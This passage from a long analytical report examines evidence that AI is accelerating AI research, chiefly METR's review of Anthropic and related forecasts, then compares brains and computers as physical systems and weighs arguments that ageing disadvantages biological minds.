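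| Growth under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval reflects statistical noise under one method, so the range across methods better shows how fragile the estimate is. At the bottom of that range, there is almost no acceleration. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

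METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

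Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers move faster. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

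METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR could also lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The arrangement was still a real test, because METR could state its conclusions and how far they depended on hidden evidence. But the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up currently depends on trust in METR's judgement.

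METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's code contributions in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, it put the share for September at more than 90 per cent. A typical Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

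Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR shows why. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if writing code then took no time, they could only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore means that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that engineers now write more code for each useful idea, in which case much of the extra code is worth less.

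The share of research that Claude leads would be more informative. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The figure is a rough estimate because it comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same controlled test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the result. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. On this task, which has a fixed goal and an automatic score, AI went from roughly matching a skilled person to far exceeding one in under a year.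 The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

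The human choices in this test were bad by design. According to a footnote, at 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The trend from 51 to 64 per cent is some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but 64 per cent does not mean that Claude chooses research steps better than Anthropic's researchers do.

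Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

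Such help should show up in algorithmic progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders have also overestimated how fast this compute was growing, they have credited it with gains that came from better methods, which would strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold back a large AI workforce.

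### Is anyone else speeding up?

If AI is accelerating research, it should do so at more than one company. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its models, going back to 2022, predict a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The measure is perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that perplexity tracks the basic process behind modern AI, learning to predict (or equivalently, compress) a very large body of data.

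Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it. However, the faster rate depends on the few models OpenAI has built since February. A model could also get better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at anything else. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

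An earlier acceleration shows that a good new method can speed up AI progress, whether or not AI discovers it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of ability, then checked which better predicted unseen data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

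### A jump, a faster pace or an explosion?

The acceleration at Anthropic could be a single jump, a lasting but steady increase in pace, or the early part of a self-sustaining explosion. All three can produce the same score after one year.

Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 29 points in the year after October 2025, which is roughly what METR's estimate implies. A single breakthrough could have added 14 points while the old pace continued. The pace could also have increased to 29 points a year and stayed there. Or it could have started at 15 points a year and been compounding since, more than tripling every year.

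| Months since October 2025 | One-off jump | Steady speed-up | Compounding speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 15 | 33 | 36 | 44 |
| 18 | 37 | 44 | 63 |
| 24 | 44 | 58 | 125 |

At the end of the first year, the pace in the three cases is 15, 29 and 50 points a year. But measuring the current pace requires several models released close together. In the last three months of that year, a steady speed-up adds about 7 points and a compounding one about 11, and versions of what seems to be the same model can differ by more than 1.5 points.

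The real data appear to jump at Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one step at Mythos and no other change, but the scores of newer internal models count against that reading. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this account, human research caused part of the apparent doubling, so less of it could be due to AI.

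AI would have to help more every year just to sustain a steady speed-up, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much help METR's estimate implies. Ability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so doubling the overall pace through software alone means finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Because the easy ideas run out sooner, Cotra raises the estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

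The two figures, ten and twelve, are encouragingly close, but neither is reliable. Cotra's assumes that labour and compute matter equally, for which there is little evidence. Self-reports tend to be too high, as METR has found with software developers. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

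Over the next year or two, several kinds of data could distinguish a jump from a steady speed-up or an explosion. If the next few models return to the old slope, the acceleration was mostly a jump. If the pace keeps rising, it will matter whether the company's staff and compute were also growing faster, because an explosion has to continue without such outside help. A company could test this directly by holding some research teams' compute fixed and seeing whether they still speed up. It would also help to know whether new generations of models arrive at shorter intervals, and whether other developers move from 1.4 times towards 2. All of this requires tests that models have not already nearly maxed out, and Bot Mutiny notes that models are increasingly close to maxing out Anthropic's tests.

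### Sixty years without evidence?

In December 2025, sixty years after Good's paper, a critic could reasonably object that the intelligence explosion was still a hypothesis without empirical validation. Computers had long helped people design better computers, but nobody had shown that AI was speeding up AI progress.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of Good's argument, which requires machines that are good at designing machines. AI now writes most of the code at a leading developer, beats skilled people at making training code efficient, and has run a small research project from start to finish. The argument also requires that this work speed up progress. METR's assessment is the first substantial evidence that it does, though it covers one company for one year, and its strongest part is secret.

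The part of the hypothesis it is named for remains untested. Nobody has observed AI progress that keeps accelerating without more staff, money or chips, or an AI designing its own successor. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but bottlenecks often become visible only when progress reaches them. Anthropic has already reached one, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

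### What researchers and forecasters expect

In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers at companies and universities about the automation of AI research. Twenty of them called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in what they are building.

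AI progress in 2026 has mostly come earlier than forecasters expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast was for the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model had raised it from about 5 hours to about 12, and by March she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

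Cotra now writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The data cannot yet establish whether it will compound. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on research and projected that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the two figures, under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, would reach 100 per cent in early 2028. Neither extrapolation accounts for the fact that the last part of research may be the hardest to automate.

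OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which roughly agrees with Patel's forecast of a couple of years at most.

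Naam is the clearest dissenter. He thinks data from real workplaces should replace extrapolations from tests, and that the workplace data show AI is less capable and improving more slowly than the tests suggest. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was likewise unsurprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work of AI development but people still choose its direction, or AI systems build their own successors. The company thinks a stall is unlikely and that it is probably heading for the second future. It writes that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

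Much of this disagreement is about judgement. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. If so, the remaining human share of research could shrink quickly. If judgement improves much more slowly than coding, people will remain the bottleneck, and AI will speed them up without replacing them. METR's request for new evaluations is a good test of this because models have scored zero so far, so any real improvement would be easy to notice.

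## How do brains and computers compare as physical systems?

AI could overtake people and later lose its lead if brains turned out to be the better kind of machine. Neurons and silicon chips differ in speed, size and energy use by factors of thousands or millions, but these differences are a poor guide to how fast or how well a brain or computer can think.

The table compares a brain with current AI hardware. The hardware figures for memory, power and operations are for Rubin, an NVIDIA chip now in full production.

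| | Human brain | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | about 4 pulses per second per neuron, on average | billions of clock cycles per second |
| Signal speed | tens of metres per second at most | about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Size | has to fit inside a skull | up to a whole data centre |
| Memory | at most about 50 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes per chip, 20.7 per rack of 72 chips |
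| Power | about 20 watts | about 2,500 watts per chip, with its share of other equipment |
| Operations per second | perhaps 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 × 10^15 per chip |

### Signals, size and memory

A neuron signals by firing, which sends an electrical pulse down a fibre (the axon) to junctions with other cells (synapses). *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that neurons can fire up to 500 times a second and would transmit the most information at about 250, but average only about 4. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey attributes this low average to the brain having evolved to send as much information as possible per unit of energy, which it does best at a rate below 10 times a second.

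Signals also travel much more slowly in a brain than in a computer. At 100 metres per second, a nerve signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the length of the brain's longest internal fibres. Light in an optical fibre takes about 1.5 microseconds, a thousandth of that time, to cross a 300-metre data centre, which is 2,000 times as long.

The example makes the brain look faster than it usually is. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites speeds of up to 27 metres per second for cortical axons in monkeys, and calculates that a signal must travel at about 30 metres per second to cross a human brain in 5 milliseconds. Most connections are slower. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) stimulated the brains of 17 patients through implanted electrodes and found many slow connections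 and a few fast ones.

Slow signals make it harder for a brain to grow. A bigger brain has longer fibres, which must be thicker to keep delays short, and it needs more food. An infant's brain already uses close to half of the body's energy. Computers can be expanded much further. For example, NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 Rubin chips.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that a brain's synapses could store roughly 50 terabytes, based on about 10^14 synapses that can each store 5 bits. One rack of Rubin chips can hold more than that, including the slower memory attached to its ordinary processors. Zheng and Meister consider even 50 terabytes a vast overestimate of what a brain contains, because the human genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes and a person who took in 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would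 add less than 4 gigabytes. However, the figure of 10 bits a second is disputed, and the dispute matters for movement.

### How many operations does a brain perform?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many operations per second would be enough to match everything a brain can do, given the right software. The brain's operations can't just be counted, because it does not do arithmetic on numbers as a chip does. Carlsmith therefore consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the answer. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another starts with the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and a physical limit on the energy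 efficiency of computing to set an upper bound on the operations needed.

A crude version of the first method assumes that 10^14 synapses each receive 4 signals a second and that each signal takes one multiplication and one addition, which gives 8 × 10^14 operations per second. Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. The range is wide because neuroscientists don't know how much of a neuron's chemistry matters. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons they had mapped by 1986, no simulation in 2020 behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations.

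This uncertainty also applies to energy use. A data centre with 40,000 chips and 100 megawatts of power has 2,500 watts per chip, so we can work out how much power each estimate would require if the chips ran at full capacity.

| Operations per second needed | Rubin chips | Power | Compared with a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1/400 | 6 watts | a third |
| 10^15 | 1/4 | 625 watts | 31 times |
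| 10^17 | 25 | 62,500 watts | about 3,100 times |
| 10^21 | 250,000 | 625 megawatts | about 31 million times |

At the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range, the chip is more efficient than the brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is far more efficient, but the difference hardly matters economically. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip's 625 watts cost about 6 cents an hour, and even 62,500 watts cost about $6. Real chips are less efficient than these figures imply because they rarely run at full capacity.

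*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, though not impossible in principle, because its computations would need far more power than civilisation can supply. The paper's example is the supercomputer Frontier, which uses 21 megawatts for 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. At that efficiency, 10^15 operations per second take about 12,500 watts, 20 times as much as they take on Rubin chips. The difference comes from precision, since Frontier's figure is for 64-bit numbers, while AI models work well with 16 bits or fewer. If 10^17 operations per second are enough to match a brain, a single 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips could match 1,600 brains. The objection therefore holds only if matching a brain takes close to as much computation as Carlsmith's unlikely upper figure, or if superintelligence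 needs enormously more computation than a brain does.

### Why faster signals do not mean equally fast thoughts

The clock on a 2-gigahertz chip ticks 500 million times as often as the average neuron fires, but AI models don't think anywhere near 500 million times as fast as people. If they did, a model could do a year's worth of human thinking in about a sixteenth of a second.

Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a speed of 62.2 tokens a second for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. This is about 2,800 words a minute, or 23 times the 120 words a minute of the advanced typist in Zheng and Meister's example. Writing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed, since a model may write out thousands of words of reasoning where a person sees the answer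 at once. But the 23-fold difference is far smaller than the 500-million-fold ratio.

The brain makes up for slow signals by doing many things at once. People can recognise an object in about half a second. Even at 250 pulses a second, that allows at most 125 pulses in a row, so the work has to be spread across huge numbers of neurons acting in parallel. Each cycle of a chip is far shorter but completes a much smaller share of the work.

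Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Rubin can perform 4 × 10^15 operations a second but reads 19.2 terabytes a second, or one byte for every 208 operations. With 16-bit weights, a single conversation needs about one operation per byte. The chip therefore has to serve about 200 conversations at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and this doesn't make any of the conversations faster. Brains store memories in the same synapses that do the computing. If every synapse is used 4 times a second, the brain draws on about 250 terabytes of stored information a second, 13 times as much as the chip reads.

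When a model is split across more chips, each chip has less to read, but the chips have to communicate more. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this for NVIDIA's older H100 chips. The chips have to combine their results about four times in every layer of the network, and starting each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, more than four times as long as light needs to cross the 300-metre data centre. Launching each calculation takes another 4 microseconds. For a model with 80 layers, these delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per pass, which would limit the chips to fewer than 300 passes a second even if the arithmetic took no time.

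Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. Erdil found that a 70-billion-weight model runs fastest on 24 chips, at 189 tokens a second. Even that speed requires a smaller model to predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check. Across five models, the top speeds ranged from 106 to 215 tokens a second.

Companies can buy some extra speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode about 2.5 times as fast, or about 132 tokens a second. Bostrom's hypothetical mind, which is ten thousand times faster than a person, would write about 27,000 tokens a second by the typist's standard, about 200 times as many as the fast mode. Erdil found that each new generation of NVIDIA chips raised speed by about 25 per cent at a given cost. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 24 generations, although a different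 kind of chip, such as one that keeps the whole model in memory next to its arithmetic units, might achieve it sooner. For now, extra chips are much better for running more copies of a model than for making one copy think faster, so hardware is better suited to collective superintelligence than to speed superintelligence.

### What machines gain from being digital

A digital model is a list of numbers that any suitable computer can store and run, so developers can copy a trained model exactly. Each new surgeon has to train for decades, but a company that has trained one model can run a second copy as soon as it has the hardware. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the equations of fluid flow did not each have to learn mathematics. But copies share the same blind spots, so 10,000 of them are less useful for catching mistakes than 10,000 people with different educations.

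Copies can also pool what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers this the decisive advantage. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that each copy sees different data and calculates how its weights should change in response. The copies then average these changes, and each applies the average. They remain identical, and every copy benefits from data that only one of them saw. Hinton says that copies with a trillion weights exchange something like a trillion bits.

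People have to teach each other through a much narrower channel. In TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton estimates that a sentence contains about 100 bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages, because languages that are spoken faster carry less information per syllable. At that rate, a trillion bits would take about 800 years to say. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since many of the bits the copies exchange are redundant, and one book can teach millions of readers. The machines' method also works only while the copies have the same structure and similar weights. Two models with different designs have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do.

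Software can also be paused, restored and run again. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, contrasts this with living things, which have "no pause button" and cannot go back to an earlier state, and sees the difference as a reason to think that AI can never be conscious. Being able to restore software is also very useful for AI research, because a researcher can give the same model the same problem twice with one thing changed. Nobody can do that with a person, who remembers the first attempt.

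Developers can also edit a model by changing its weights or the program around them. This advantage is limited because they understand little of what individual weights do. They still make most of their changes through further training.

### Hinton's argument about mortal computation

All of these abilities depend on separating software from hardware, and Hinton argues that this separation has drawbacks. To run the same program identically on millions of chips, manufacturers have to make the chips very precisely, and the chips have to use energy to force every component to behave as an exact 0 or 1.

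*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware can save energy by using its own physics to do a calculation instead of simulating it digitally. No two such chips would be exactly alike. A learning algorithm could adapt to one chip's irregularities, but the resulting weights would suit only that chip. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. Brains also work this way, since your synapses are adjusted to your own neurons and would be useless in another person's brain.

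Mortal computers can pass on their knowledge only by teaching a younger machine to imitate an older one's outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. Digital machines can share weights directly. They can also use backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change, which he says scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computers probably acquire knowledge far better than brains do and could soon greatly surpass human intelligence. Noema summarises his view as a belief that digital computation will one day prevail, though TeamDay notes that this depends on energy being cheap.

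The argument is strong on sharing knowledge but weaker on intelligence. If a brain learns a thousand times as much from each example as a model does, a thousand copies of the model that pool their learning only match the brain. Knowing more facts than anyone else also doesn't guarantee better judgement, as the mixed record of today's models in AI research shows. Still, the number of copies can keep growing, while the brain's efficiency stays about the same.

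*Mortal Computation* (2023) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that human-level AI may require researchers to at least consider mortal computation, or even abandon the immortal kind entirely, and it cites climate change as one reason to care about the energy savings. The case for saving energy is reasonable, but the suggestion that general intelligence might need mortal hardware looks weaker after 2026, when ordinary digital systems solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians.

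### What brains still do better

The usual estimate of the brain's power use is 20 watts. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation in the cortex takes only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication takes 3.5. Quanta Magazine reports that hard thinking raises the brain's energy use by just 5 per cent. But a brain needs a body, and since the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, the whole person runs on roughly 100 watts. NVIDIA projects that its Rubin systems will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. If that holds in practice, the energy gap between computers and brains is closing quickly for at least some work.

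People can learn Go and language from far fewer examples than AI systems are trained on. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. The gap in language is wider. A person who heard speech at 160 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.1 billion words, or 1.5 billion tokens, in twenty years. NVIDIA's example of a large training run uses 100 trillion tokens, nearly 70,000 times as many.

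Comparing how much text a child and a model learn from is not entirely fair. A child also learns by seeing and touching, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its text. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. But there is little sign that developers have learned to train a leading model on an amount of text close to what a person encounters.

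The gap in computation is much smaller. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years. According to Jared Kaplan's December 2026 figures for Anthropic, most of the Claude models the company released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than 100 times the brain's total.

**Learning continuously.** Synapses keep changing throughout life, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it does not become more skilled with use. Developers partly compensate by letting models take in long inputs, up to a million tokens for Claude Opus 5 (about 78 hours of speech), and by having agents keep notes for later use. Still, a new employee with excellent notes but no lasting memory would be at a disadvantage after a year. Frequent new models reduce the problem. Opus 5's training data ran to May 2026, and the model was on sale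 by August. However, its developer decides what goes into the next version.

**Skilled movement.** Zheng and Meister argue that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second. In their example, a typist presses 10 keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. They expect machines to outdo people at every task people now perform. They call the debate over whether self-driving cars will match human drivers "quaint", because engineers designed roads for drivers who act on information this slowly.

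But their method counts the typist's choice of key and ignores the force and timing of each finger. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most neurons and carries most of a person's information. If they are right, repairing a pipe under a sink may demand much more of a machine than the few conscious decisions involved suggest. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are not evidence about how well robots can use their hands. Superintelligence does not require hands, but machines would need them, or people willing to do the work, to build and maintain their own hardware.

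**Growing from common materials.** A brain grows from food, following instructions that fit in less than a gigabyte. A single Rubin rack contains 1,296 main processor, networking and memory chips, made in some of the most precise factories in the world. Stellar Moments reports that Hinton sees easy fabrication and low energy use as what mortal computation gains by giving up immortality. AI has not narrowed the gap in ease of fabrication, and has become more dependent on specialised factories. However, a person takes about twenty years to become an adult, while a finished chip can run a fully trained model on its first day.

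### Physics or engineering?

Some of the brain's limits come from being made of neurons, so training and education cannot remove them. The speed of a signal in an insulated axon rises roughly in proportion to the axon's diameter. To carry signals ten times as fast, an axon has to be about ten times as thick, with a hundred times the cross-sectional area. A brain rebuilt with such axons would not fit in a skull, and its signals would still be hundreds of thousands of times slower than light in an optical fibre.

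Physics allows machines to be more energy-efficient than the brain. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* finds that neurons compute about a hundred million times less efficiently than the theoretical ideal. Chips waste energy mostly by moving data. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Engineers can reduce the energy spent on moving data by putting memory closer to where computation happens, as the brain does.

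Learning from few examples and learning continuously are also engineering problems. The brain proves that a physical system can do both, and no law of physics limits either to living tissue. But people watched birds fly for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane, so the brain's example doesn't guarantee that anyone will soon work out how to build a machine that learns in these ways.

Machines may not be able to combine every advantage, though. If engineers save energy by exploiting the quirks of each chip, they can no longer copy models exactly or share weights directly. They could train models on digital hardware and run the finished models on analog chips, but each analog chip would need some training of its own. Whether that is attractive depends on the price of electricity, so how much future machines resemble brains may depend on whether Hinton's condition of cheap energy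 holds.

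## Do ageing and death put biological minds at a disadvantage?

A brain takes decades to train, declines with age and then dies with most of what it has learned. Some writers treat this as the main reason to expect machines to take over. In an interview with Platt in *Superhumanism*, Hans Moravec complained that people live just long enough to start working things out before their brains deteriorate.

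### The argument from mortality

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a fuller version of the argument in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). Every cell runs thousands of chemical processes that sometimes go wrong at random, in too many ways for any low-level repair scheme to correct every error. To repair larger damage, a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where, and it has none. Many computers, by contrast, keep spare copies of their most important programs and check them routinely.

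Minsky expected doctors to replace nearly every worn-out organ eventually, since a heart is only a pump. But someone who received a whole new brain would lose the knowledge that made them who they were. He also thought that longer lives would not be enough, because people learn slowly. He cited a review by Thomas Landauer which found that people retain at most about 2 bits a second. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would retain at most about three billion bits, or 0.4 gigabytes.

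Minsky proposed that people replace their brains part by part with better machinery, and so become machines themselves. He answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children". He saw mortality as a reason for people to change what they are made of, which is different from a separate population of machines superseding them.

The TechTalks essay first argues that, under the second law of thermodynamics, every ordered structure breaks down unless it is repaired. The resources needed for repair supposedly grow faster than the structure's size and lifespan, so natural selection favours reproduction over endless maintenance. The second argument is that life is a process of preserving information, so a machine that takes in energy and stores, copies and uses information would be alive. The third is that near-perfect repair takes too many resources in large, complex organisms,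 which is why people age. The essay then presents AI as evolution's next step.

The second argument adds little to the case from mortality, because a machine could outlast people without being alive. The essay supports it with NASA's definition of life, but that definition calls life a self-sustaining *chemical* system, which seems to exclude a program running on a chip. We can check the claims in the other two arguments against physics and biology.

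### Does physics require ageing?

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system never decreases. A living body is not isolated, because it takes in food and oxygen and gives off heat and waste. The essay compares a body to a cup of tea that cools to room temperature, but a body is more like a cup on a hotplate, which stays hot for as long as the electricity lasts.

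For an open system of this kind, physicists often split the change in entropy into two parts:

*dS = d_iS + d_eS*

The change in a system's entropy has two parts: the entropy that processes inside it produce, which is never negative, and the entropy it exchanges with its surroundings, which can be negative. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat at a body temperature of about 310 kelvin, so the heat carries away about 0.32 joules per kelvin of entropy every second (100 divided by 310). If the body produces entropy at the same rate, its total entropy stays constant, and the second law allows this to continue for as long as the food lasts. *The Winding Road from Origin to Emergence (of Life)* credits the physicist Erwin Schrödinger with the underlying point that a living thing can stay ordered only as part of a larger system that supplies it with energy.

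Some gerontologists have argued that the bodily processes that remove entropy must wear out, so that disorder accumulates until the body dies. The physicist Jos Uffink (2000), in *Time and Ageing*, replied that this does not follow from the second law of thermodynamics, which leaves open whether the body produces entropy faster than it exports it. He also doubted that ageing is simply an increase in entropy, since a person locked in a freezing cell would lose entropy but die of cold rather than grow younger.

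The entropy-based approach still has defenders. *The entropic view of aging* associates ageing with a state in which energy dissipation outweighs the body's capacity for maintenance and repair. That may well describe an old body, but it doesn't explain why repair falls behind. The TechTalks essay has a similar gap. It claims that a complex open system has to keep *increasing* its energy supply to prevent disorder from growing, but a steady supply is enough if damage occurs at a steady rate.

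The best evidence that physics permits this comes from hydra, small freshwater relatives of jellyfish. Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues (2015), in *Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra*, studied 2,256 of them in two laboratories, in groups as old as 41 years. Their death rate was very low and did not rise with age, and their fertility did not systematically decline. *Hydra's Lasting Partnership with Microbes* extrapolates that 5 per cent of laboratory hydra would still be alive after 1,400 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of death of about 0.2 per cent a year.

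Nobody has observed a hydra for nearly that long, and *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis* confirms that one species ages when it lives at 10 °C. Still, if the second law of thermodynamics made ageing unavoidable for animals, hydra could not go for decades without ageing. The TechTalks essay concedes that hydra barely age, so it bases its argument on the resources needed to maintain large bodies.

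Hydra are a poor model for preserving a mind, though. According to Schaible and colleagues, they may avoid ageing because they have a simple body with few cell types, many stem cells and a constant turnover of cells. A person's memories depend on particular connections between particular neurons. Constantly replacing those neurons might keep the brain young but erase much of what the person knew.

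#### Do big bodies cost more to maintain?

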